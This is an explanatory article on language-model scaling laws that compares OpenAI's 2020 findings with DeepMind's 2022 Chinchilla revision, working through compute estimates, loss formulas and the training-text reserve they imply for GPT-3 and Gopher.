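# The Chinchilla scaling revision of 2022 and the unused training text it revealed

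## Model size, training text and the question of an unused reserve

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train one on a large body of writing, and the computing power this takes depends almost entirely on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text, and the two best-known studies of that choice disagree. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, concluded in 2020 that most of any extra computing power should go into making the model larger. Researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same parent company as Google, concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow together.

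If the DeepMind researchers were right, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and several larger models after it were trained on far too little text for the computing power they used. The 2022 revision therefore also raises the historical question of whether the field had recognised that it had a reserve of useful training text. The answer depends on how a few technical terms are defined, and heavily on what "recognised" means.

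### Parameters, tokens and loss

A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers use "size" to mean the number of parameters, which they write as $N$. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training are roughly 210 billion words. $D$ is the number of tokens a model processes in training, so a passage counts twice if the model processes it twice.

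One full pass through a dataset is an *epoch*. Large training runs often mix several datasets and repeat some more than others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 3.4 epochs of Wikipedia but only 0.44 of an epoch of a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers sampled more often from the sources they thought better. "300 billion tokens" is therefore the length of the training run, and the collection of text it drew from can be larger or smaller.

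During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the *loss* measures how poorly it predicted the text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.30 nats; at 11 per cent the loss would be 2.21. Training then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No model can reach a loss of zero, because real text is not fully predictable.

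Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a *scaling law* is a formula fitted to that pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ample text the loss varies as $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Researchers use such laws to extrapolate. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to try out. Nobody derived these curves from first principles, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in their list of caveats that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws they proposed.

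### Why training costs about 6ND

*Training compute*, written $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on a decimal number. For models like GPT-3, $C$ can be estimated from $N$ and $D$ alone.

To predict the next token, the model runs the text forward through its parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass costs about $2N$ operations per token. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. That requires two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters themselves and one for the intermediate results that link the layers, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore adds about $4N$. The total is $6N$ operations per token, and over the whole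 run

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For GPT-3 this gives $6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Brown and colleagues report $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ because they use the unrounded size of 174.6 billion parameters. They also give it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years.

The shortcut leaves out the attention step, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The cost of that step depends on the length of the passage as well as on the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues put it at under 10 per cent of the total for the models they examined, and for GPT-3 itself the formula in the OpenAI study makes it less than 2 per cent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study, compared $6ND$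 with a full operation count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut. (Their count includes the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left those tables out of $N$. At GPT-3's size they are a tiny share of the total, though in very small models they are not.)

The same arithmetic has since appeared in regulatory guidance. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an example from the European Commission's guidance, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives $7.52 \times 10^{22}$.

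### One budget, two ways to spend it

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget in advance, since it knows how many chips it has and for how long. It can also, as a rule, afford to train its largest model only once. With $C$ fixed, the formula fixes the product $N \times D$, so every extra parameter has to come out of the text. These four runs would all have cost what GPT-3 cost:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
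|---|---|---|
| 350 billion | 150 billion | 0.4 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 87.5 billion | 600 billion | 6.9 |
| 17.5 billion | 3 trillion | 171 |

Neither extreme is attractive. A huge model that processes very little text stops long before it has learned what it could. A small model soon has little left to gain from further text, because it lacks the capacity. Somewhere between the two lies a split with the lowest loss, and that split is what *compute-optimal* means. In the notation of Hoffmann and colleagues, if $L(N,D)$ is the final loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens, then

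$$N_{opt}(C),\ D_{opt}(C) = \underset{N,D\ \text{s.t.}\ \text{FLOPs}(N,D)=C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ L(N,D).$$

In words: among all the pairs that cost exactly $C$, take the one with the lowest loss.

Both studies agree that a compute-optimal training run stops before the model has learned all it can. The loss is still falling at that point, but the same operations would reduce it more in a larger model. GPT-3 would therefore have improved with more text on either view, so this fact doesn't show which view is right.

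A model that is not compute-optimal can still outperform one that is. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a short account for DeepMind's website, that PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, outperformed their Chinchilla model on a range of tasks. PaLM was not compute-optimal, but it had about five times the compute. The definition of compute-optimal also excludes the cost of running the model after training. Developers who care about that cost train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than the optimum, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

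The two studies disagree about how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training tokens. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that, for compute $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. Under this *2020 law*, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and process about 1.9 times as many tokens.

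In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should each grow roughly as $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is the training compute. Under this *Chinchilla law*, named after the model they trained to test it, a tenfold increase in compute should go with about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, so the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

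### What recognising the reserve could mean

"Recognising" a reserve of training text can mean three different things. A researcher can know that the web holds far more writing than any model has processed. A laboratory can have the text ready for training, having downloaded it, filtered out the junk, removed the duplicates and stored the result. A researcher can also know that training on the text is worth the compute, meaning that additional compute would lower the loss more if used for extra tokens than for extra parameters.

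Developers can know that text exists, and even collect and clean it, without training on it, as the GPT-3 paper shows. Brown and colleagues described Common Crawl as nearly a trillion words, enough to train their largest model without ever repeating a sequence. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, then left more than half of those tokens unused. They explained that, based on the 2020 analysis, they were training much larger models on "many fewer tokens than is typical".

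That was a reasonable decision given the 2020 law. Under its formula, 300 billion tokens were enough for a training run with GPT-3's compute, so the leftover text had little value. Someone who accepted the law could have owned a clean copy of every page in Common Crawl without considering the unused text a reserve.

The third kind of knowledge, about what the text is worth, requires a measure of *data headroom*, which is how many more tokens a model could have processed to reach the compute-optimal number for the same budget. If a run processed $D$ tokens with compute $C$, the headroom is $D_{opt}(C) - D$, or less if there isn't enough text to fill that gap.

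Under that definition, headroom depends on the compute budget $C$, as the estimates from Hoffmann and colleagues show for a run of 300 billion tokens. At $1.23 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the optimum is about 205 billion tokens, so the run is already past it and has no headroom. At $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, the budget they assign to DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, the optimum is 1.5 trillion tokens and the headroom is 1.2 trillion. At $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, the optimum is about 21 trillion tokens (an extrapolation far beyond their experiments), and it is unclear whether that much good text exists.

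Headroom therefore depends on how much computing power a laboratory has, as well as on the text. The same archive of web pages can be useless as extra training material to a laboratory with a small cluster and very useful to one with a large cluster. A researcher in 2015 who knew that the web was enormous and ignored nearly all of it was not necessarily making a mistake. The reserve appeared as computing budgets grew, which makes it harder to say when anyone should have noticed it.

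By the same estimates, a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, is compute-optimal at about 3.7 trillion tokens, 3.4 trillion more than GPT-3 was trained on. Training on that much text would have taken $3.85 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, about twelve times the compute OpenAI used. With the compute budget held fixed, training on more text requires a smaller model, so the shortfall is much less than 3.4 trillion tokens.

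### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of these questions. The fitted experiments of 2020 and 2022 address how much extra text helps. They were controlled but used mostly small models, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at full scale. Later re-analyses test whether the fits are reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), for instance, partly reconstructs the DeepMind data to repeat one of the fits, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbs the inputs to see how much the conclusion changes. Other calculations use a fitted formula to estimate how a real model such as GPT-3 would have performed with a different split between model size and token count, so their results can be no more reliable than the formula.

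Some laboratories published records of the training text they had. Papers on individual models often list datasets, token counts and epochs, as the GPT-3 paper does.

Estimates of how much text existed are rough. One of the main sources is *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, since revised. It cites earlier work that estimated the size of Google's index at tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015 and found that it varied a great deal over time. Converting pages into usable tokens requires further assumptions about how long the pages are and how many are worth keeping.

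The most direct evidence of whether people recognised the unused reserve before March 2022 is what they wrote at the time in papers, blog posts and forum discussions. This evidence is also the least complete. Laboratories do not publish everything their staff know, so silence in the papers is weak evidence of ignorance. Their training runs are better evidence on that point, because a laboratory that knew what the extra text was worth had every reason to devote compute to it.

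## The 2020 experiments that favoured larger models over more text

OpenAI published the study by Kaplan and colleagues on 23 January 2020. The researchers trained Transformers, the type of neural network GPT-3 uses, with sizes from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 would be more than a hundred times larger than the largest of them.

These counts leave out the embedding tables so that nearly all the models fall on one curve, rather than on different curves for shallow and deep models. At a fixed size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, so Kaplan and colleagues could ignore shape and describe a model by its size alone.

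The training text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Each link had to have earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for net approval), a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. WebText2 held 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and the researchers kept 660 million of the tokens for testing.

At each training step, a model processes a batch of text and then adjusts its parameters once. The standard run had 250,000 steps, with batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each. This came to 524,288 tokens per step and about 131 billion over the whole run, so a model went through WebText2 nearly six times. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then declined to zero by the end.

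The researchers tracked each model's loss as it trained, and for each compute budget they identified the model with the lowest loss after using that much compute. This saved many runs, because they did not need a separate one for every budget, but it meant that the evidence about short training came largely from the early parts of long runs. They acknowledged that they had not tried the higher learning rates that might suit a short run.

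### Three formulas for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate formulas for separate bottlenecks. If text is plentiful and the model trains until its loss has almost stopped falling, only size matters:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

If the model is large and the text is scarce, the amount of text matters instead:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.$$

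To measure this second relationship, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving. Here $D$ is the dataset size, counting each token once even if the model trained on it repeatedly.

Side by side, these formulas seem to favour text: doubling the dataset lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, against 5 per cent for doubling the parameters. But neither formula includes the cost of training. To divide a compute budget, the researchers needed to know how quickly the loss falls as a model of a given size trains, and for that they fitted

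$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{6.5\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2100}{S_{min}}\right)^{0.76},$$

where $S_{min}$ is the number of training steps after a correction for batch size. The parameter term is the loss the model would end up with after unlimited training on unlimited text. The step term is the part that further training can still remove.

This formula predicts a loss of 3.11 for a model with 100 million parameters after 10,000 corrected steps. Training it for ten times as many steps lowers the loss to 2.86, while training a model ten times as large for the original 10,000 steps lowers it to 2.65. Both changes use roughly ten times the compute, but increasing the model's size reduces the loss much more. Very early in training, adding steps helps more because the step term is still large. The best split of compute between model size and training steps is where the two effects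 balance.

The correction for batch size needs some explaining, because it changed the result a good deal. Larger batches let a laboratory spread the work over more machines and finish sooner. Beyond a certain size, though, adding text to the batch improves each adjustment very little, so compute goes to waste. This threshold is the *critical batch size*. The researchers found that it depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model, and that it roughly doubles for every 13 per cent fall in the loss:

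$$B_{crit} \approx \frac{2\times 10^{8}}{L^{1/0.21}}\ \text{tokens}.$$

A run with batches of exactly this size uses twice the minimum compute needed to reach its loss. Kaplan and colleagues called that minimum $C_{min}$ and stated their 2020 law in terms of it. Adjusting compute to this minimum lowered the exponent for the growth of the best model size in their data from 0.88, or $C^{0.88}$, to 0.73. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares the two fits.

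### From the formulas to the split

The derivation starts from the cost of a run. If a model with $N$ parameters takes $S$ steps with batches of $B$ tokens, then $C = 6NBS$, so $S = C/(6NB)$. Substituting this into the formula for $L(N,S)$ gives

$$L(N,C) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} + \left(\frac{6NB\,S_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha_S},$$

with $\alpha_N = 0.077$, $\alpha_S = 0.76$ and the two constants as above. For a fixed $C$, a larger $N$ shrinks the parameter term and enlarges the step term, because a bigger model can afford fewer steps. The critical batch size depends on the loss, but at the minimum the loss is not changing with $N$, so that dependence drops out. Setting the derivative to zero leaves

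$$\alpha_N\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} = \alpha_S\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{\alpha_S}.$$

The step term must therefore be about a tenth ($0.077/0.76$) of the parameter term. Whatever the budget, the best run stops when the loss is about 10 per cent above what the model would reach with unlimited training.

Since the two terms keep this proportion, each of them is a fixed fraction of the total loss. It follows that

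$$N \propto L^{-1/\alpha_N},\qquad B \propto L^{-1/\alpha_B},\qquad S \propto L^{-1/\alpha_S},$$

with $\alpha_B = 0.21$ from the critical batch size. To lower the loss by 1 per cent, a laboratory needs about 14 per cent more parameters, 5 per cent larger batches and 1.3 per cent more steps. Multiplied together, these come to 21 per cent more compute, and most of that increase is in the parameters. As an exponent, the share is

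$$N \propto C^{\,p},\qquad p = \frac{1/\alpha_N}{1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_B + 1/\alpha_S}.$$

The rounded exponents printed in the paper give $p = 0.68$, while Kaplan and colleagues state their prediction as 0.71. They also measured $p$ directly by finding the best model size at each budget, and got 0.73, the value used in the 2020 law. Since $N \times D$ must grow in proportion to $C$, the exponent for tokens is the remaining 0.27, with 0.24 from larger batches and 0.03 from extra steps. The prediction and the measurement agree fairly well, but both come from the same training runs, so a fault in those runs would affect both.

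The exponents lead to very unequal growth:

| Growth in compute | Parameters | Tokens | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 5.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 million times | 24,000 times | 42 times | 28 times | 1.5 times |

(Kaplan and colleagues round the first row to 5 and 2. Hoffmann and colleagues quote it as 5.5 and 1.8.) The last column was attractive in practice because steps must run one after another, whereas a laboratory can divide a batch among many machines. A much larger budget therefore need not mean much longer training.

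The recipe also appeared to need much less compute than the usual practice at the time, which Kaplan and colleagues took to be training a model until its loss was within 2 per cent of its final level. By their formulas, a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer steps and 65 per cent less compute. The model did not have to be exactly the best size, since one between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needed at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

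### A separate rule about overfitting

Another formula in the paper also links model size to text, and its exponent happens to be almost the same:

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}.$$

This rule concerns *overfitting*, which is what happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and predicts unseen text less well as a result. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on subsets of WebText2, the smallest only about a thousandth of the whole, and fitted all the results with one formula:

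$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}.$$

In this fit, $\alpha_N$ is 0.076 and $\alpha_D$ is 0.103, and their ratio is 0.74. Repeating a run with a different random starting point changed the loss by about 0.02. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* therefore calculates how much distinct text a model needs to keep the overfitting penalty below that. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which is roughly all of WebText2. A model of GPT-3's size would need about a trillion.

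This rule ignores compute and gives the amount of text a model needs if it can go over that text as often as is useful. The 2020 law specifies how long to train when compute is limited. The researchers warned that the overfitting rule "does not typically represent maximally compute-efficient training". They also noted that text grows more slowly than the model in both cases, whereas 2017 work led by Joel Hestness had found dataset size growing faster than model size.

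### The contradiction the researchers found

Under the overfitting rule, the distinct text a compute-optimal model needs grows with the compute budget as $C^{0.54}$, while the text it processes under the 2020 law grows only as about $C^{0.27}$. The two amounts are similar at a billion parameters. At 175 billion parameters, the model needs about a trillion tokens to avoid overfitting, but under the 2020 law training should stop after roughly 120 to 230 billion. Kaplan and colleagues found this odd because it seemed to mean that a model could overfit text it had never processed twice.

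The same problem appears in the predicted losses. For compute-optimal runs they had fitted

$$L(C_{min}) = \left(\frac{3.1\times 10^{8}}{C_{min}}\right)^{0.050},$$

with $C_{min}$ in petaflop/s-days. But $L(D)$ sets a floor, because a model cannot do better than its text permits, and with so little new text the floor falls only as about $C_{min}^{-0.03}$. The predicted loss falls faster than the floor beneath it, so at some point it must pass through. By their estimate the crossing comes at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They put the uncertainty in these values at an order of magnitude in either direction.

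Even that may be an underestimate. The paper gives two formulas for the optimal number of tokens, $4\times 10^{10} \times C_{min}^{0.26}$ in the main text and $2\times 10^{10} \times C_{min}^{0.27}$ in a summary table. The crossing falls at about $1.1 \times 10^4$ petaflop/s-days with the table's formula and about $1.1 \times 10^5$ with the main text's, so a twofold difference in tokens changes the compute at the crossing tenfold.

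The researchers wrote that the most obvious interpretation of the contradiction was that the scaling laws break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured, more boldly, that by this point a Transformer would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language text. The loss of 1.7 nats would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the unpredictability that no model can remove.

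Both interpretations keep the recommended split at smaller budgets. Another possibility was that the split was wrong and compute-optimal training needs more text. For the floor to fall as fast as the predicted loss, tokens would have to grow as $C^{0.050/0.095}$, or about $C^{0.53}$, which is close to the exponent of 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. The match may be partly luck, since $L(D)$ describes repeated passes over a fixed dataset and the 2022 exponent describes the length of a run. Still, the numbers needed for this calculation were published in January 2020.

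### The law at GPT-3's budget

GPT-3 gave the law a very expensive application later that year. If the run had used the critical batch size, half of its 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 1,820, would count as $C_{min}$. The best model size under the 2020 law is then

$$N = 1.3\times 10^{9} \times 1820^{0.73} \approx 310\ \text{billion parameters}.$$

The version in the summary table gives about 150 billion tokens, and the version in the main text gives about 280 billion. The lower figure fits the budget better, because a model with 310 billion parameters would use up GPT-3's compute after about 170 billion tokens. Training it on 280 billion would take 1.7 times that compute.

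GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The scaling law implies roughly half a token per parameter, so GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more text than it would have been under the law.

Halving the compute is an assumption, but a more exact calculation strengthens the conclusion. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, well below the critical size of about 12 million that Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives for such a run. Less compute was therefore wasted than the halving assumes, and $C_{min}$ was nearer 2,900 petaflop/s-days, for which the best model has about 440 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the law as $N = 3.6\times 10^{-6} \times C^{0.73}$, with $C$ in FLOPs and no correction for batch size, which gives about 510 billion.

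*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the ratios used for GPT-3 (1.7 tokens per parameter) and the later model PaLM (1.44) as close to what the 2020 law recommends. By the calculation above, GPT-3's ratio is about three times the recommended one, so "close" is a loose description, but it is reasonable when compared with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla recommends.

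The law was also applied far beyond the scale of the experiments that supported it. A standard training run of the largest model in the 2020 study would have taken about 14 petaflop/s-days of compute, and GPT-3 used about 260 times as much. The study estimated that the law might fail at around $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, give or take an order of magnitude, so it might already have failed at GPT-3's scale.

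In their GPT-3 experiments, Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as a power law of compute for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. This supported the trend in loss that the scaling laws described, but it was a poor test of how to divide compute between model size and text. They trained eight main models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Because no run was longer than that, they could not see what more text would have done for the largest model.

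### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 a largely overlapping OpenAI group reported that the pattern also held outside language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers to predict images, video, paired images and captions, and the answers to generated mathematics problems. In each domain they looked for the best model size at each compute budget and fitted an exponent for how that size grew with compute. The exponent was between 0.64 and 0.75 for images alone, depending on the resolution and encoding, 0.71 for video, and 0.69 for mathematics.

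They had not expected such different data to give such similar numbers. With exponents near 0.7, they estimated that the dataset should grow only as about $N^{0.4}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. They acknowledged that this ran somewhat against conventional wisdom. They concluded that the lesson from language modelling generalises, and that larger budgets should go mostly into larger models.

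The agreement provides less independent confirmation than it appears to, because the comparison reused January's exponent of 0.73 for language without measuring it again. The method was also much the same across domains, so any fault in it could have recurred in each. For language, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, later traced much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to counting only non-embedding parameters at small scale.

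Henighan and colleagues noted that they had not corrected for batch size, because that would have taken extra experiments in every domain, though they expected the effect to be small for large models. They also acknowledged that they had not yet trained any model in the regime where the optimum has far fewer tokens than parameters. Under the 2020 law, the optimum eventually reaches that regime as compute grows, and at GPT-3's budget it already has fewer tokens than parameters.

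They also returned to the contradiction, this time with small images. On their plots, the larger a model was, the closer its training curve came to the floor set by the amount of data. They suggested that a sufficiently large model would reach the floor in a single pass and gain nothing from further passes over the same data. From about that point, the compute trend would bend to follow the floor. They did not claim to be sure of this, and they showed that changing the exponent for model size by 5 per cent moved the projected crossing far. If the hypothesis was right, the best balance between model and dataset might eventually change, with overfitting determining how fast the dataset had to grow. On the January figures, text would then have to grow as about $N^{0.74}$ instead of $N^{0.4}$.

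## The 2022 experiments and the test of Chinchilla against Gopher

Between GPT-3's release and March 2022, laboratories built models up to three times its size without using more text. DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion parameters) on 300 billion tokens, AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) on the same number, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) on 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether enlarging models without adding text was a good use of compute. They asked the same question as Kaplan and colleagues, but trained larger models and varied the length of training.

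The researchers report training over 400 models, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. This total counts each training run as a model. An appendix lists 50 sizes, many of which they trained several times on different amounts of text. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 runs used models with fewer than 100 million. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection of web pages, books, news and computer code.

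In each run the learning rate fell tenfold along a cosine curve, which the researchers matched to the length of the run. Schedules more than 25 per cent longer than the run gave a clearly higher final loss. The researchers argued that the 2020 study's single fixed schedule had contributed to its conclusion in favour of larger models.

### Three estimates of the best split

The most direct estimate came from the training curves. The researchers trained each model size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they found the run with the lowest loss at that budget. Power laws fitted to these points, which form the lower envelope of the curves, gave an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

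Kaplan and colleagues had also read losses from the middle of long runs. But Hoffmann and colleagues had four schedules to choose from at each model size, and every point on their envelope fell within the last 15 per cent of its run, so they were comparing models that had nearly finished training.

For another estimate, they used only finished runs. They fixed nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and at each budget trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. They then plotted final loss against model size for each budget and called the plots IsoFLOP profiles. Each plot forms a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models so large that they processed too little text on the other. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, and the nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

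This is probably their most convincing evidence, because the optimum at each budget lies inside the range of models they trained and can be seen without trusting a formula. The researchers also repeated the exercise at four budgets on two other datasets. The exponents were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, and 0.53 and 0.47 on code from GitHub.

Finally, they fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of both sets of runs. This parametric fit gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. To compare the estimates, it helps to apply each of them to the compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher, $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs:

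| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best parameters at Gopher's budget | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 2020 law | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 485 billion | about 0.2 trillion |

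(The last row counts half of the compute as $C_{min}$, as in the calculation for GPT-3 above. The token count for the parametric fit follows from its formula.)

Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, so these are long extrapolations. When the researchers refitted the IsoFLOP results on random subsets of the data, the middle 80 per cent of the parameter exponents ran from 0.462 to 0.534. If the curve stays fixed at the largest budget they tested, that range gives a best size of about 54 to 79 billion parameters at Gopher's budget. Gopher was more than three times as large as even the upper end of this wide range.

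### The parametric formula and its optimum

The formula for the loss has three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which the researchers identify with the entropy of natural text. The size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the additional loss from the model's limited number of parameters. The text term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the additional loss from stopping training after $D$ tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas had no constant like $E$, so the loss they predicted would approach zero with unlimited parameters and training.

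Hoffmann and colleagues report $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had suggested as the entropy of language, but the two studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently, so the match means little. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggest exponents of about one half. Both fitted exponents are well below that, so real models gain less from each extra parameter or token.

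The researchers searched for the constants that best fit the logarithms of the measured losses. They measured the mismatch with a Huber loss, which counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so a few odd runs have less influence. They ran the search from 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this approach widely used and the choice of starting values entirely heuristic.

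To derive the best split, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ into the formula. This leaves the loss as a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

As in the 2020 derivation, the minimum is where the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At this point, a 1 per cent increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1 per cent increase in tokens. Since both increases cost the same, moving compute from one to the other brings no further gain. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

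$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as $C^{0.5}$. In the fit, $\beta$ is smaller, so the text term shrinks more slowly as tokens increase than the parameter term does as parameters increase. Tokens must therefore grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance.

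*Chinchilla Scaling* recovers the unrounded constants from comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file: $E = 1.6934$, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. With these values, $G$ is 1.30 and the best model for Gopher's budget has 40 billion parameters, as the Chinchilla paper reports. The rounded values give only 32 billion.

The formula also shows what was wrong with Gopher. These are the predicted losses, in nats, for Gopher, for the Chinchilla model that DeepMind trained next, and for the formula's own optimum:

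| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Optimum | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

Gopher's text term is four times its size term, so most of the loss that DeepMind could still have removed came from the shortage of text. The other two models have almost the same predicted loss despite their different sizes. Loss changes little near the best size, so a laboratory can miss that size by a factor of nearly two while only slightly increasing the loss.

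For the same reason, the choice between exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 has little effect on performance at Gopher's budget but a large effect on how much text a laboratory would want. Hoffmann and colleagues described their three estimates as comparable, but for a model with 175 billion parameters, the envelope gives 3.7 trillion tokens and the parametric fit gives 12 trillion. The researchers attributed the difference to curvature in their data. *Chinchilla Scaling* attributes it to a search that stopped too early, and finds about 20 tokens per parameter after correcting this.

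### How to read the table of model sizes

Hoffmann and colleagues published a table with the compute and text needed to make models of various sizes optimal, using the envelope estimate. The last column here compares the compute with GPT-3's:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | $1.21 \times 10^{20}$ | 1/2,600 |
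| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | $1.23 \times 10^{22}$ | 1/26 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.8 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | $3.85 \times 10^{24}$ | 12 |
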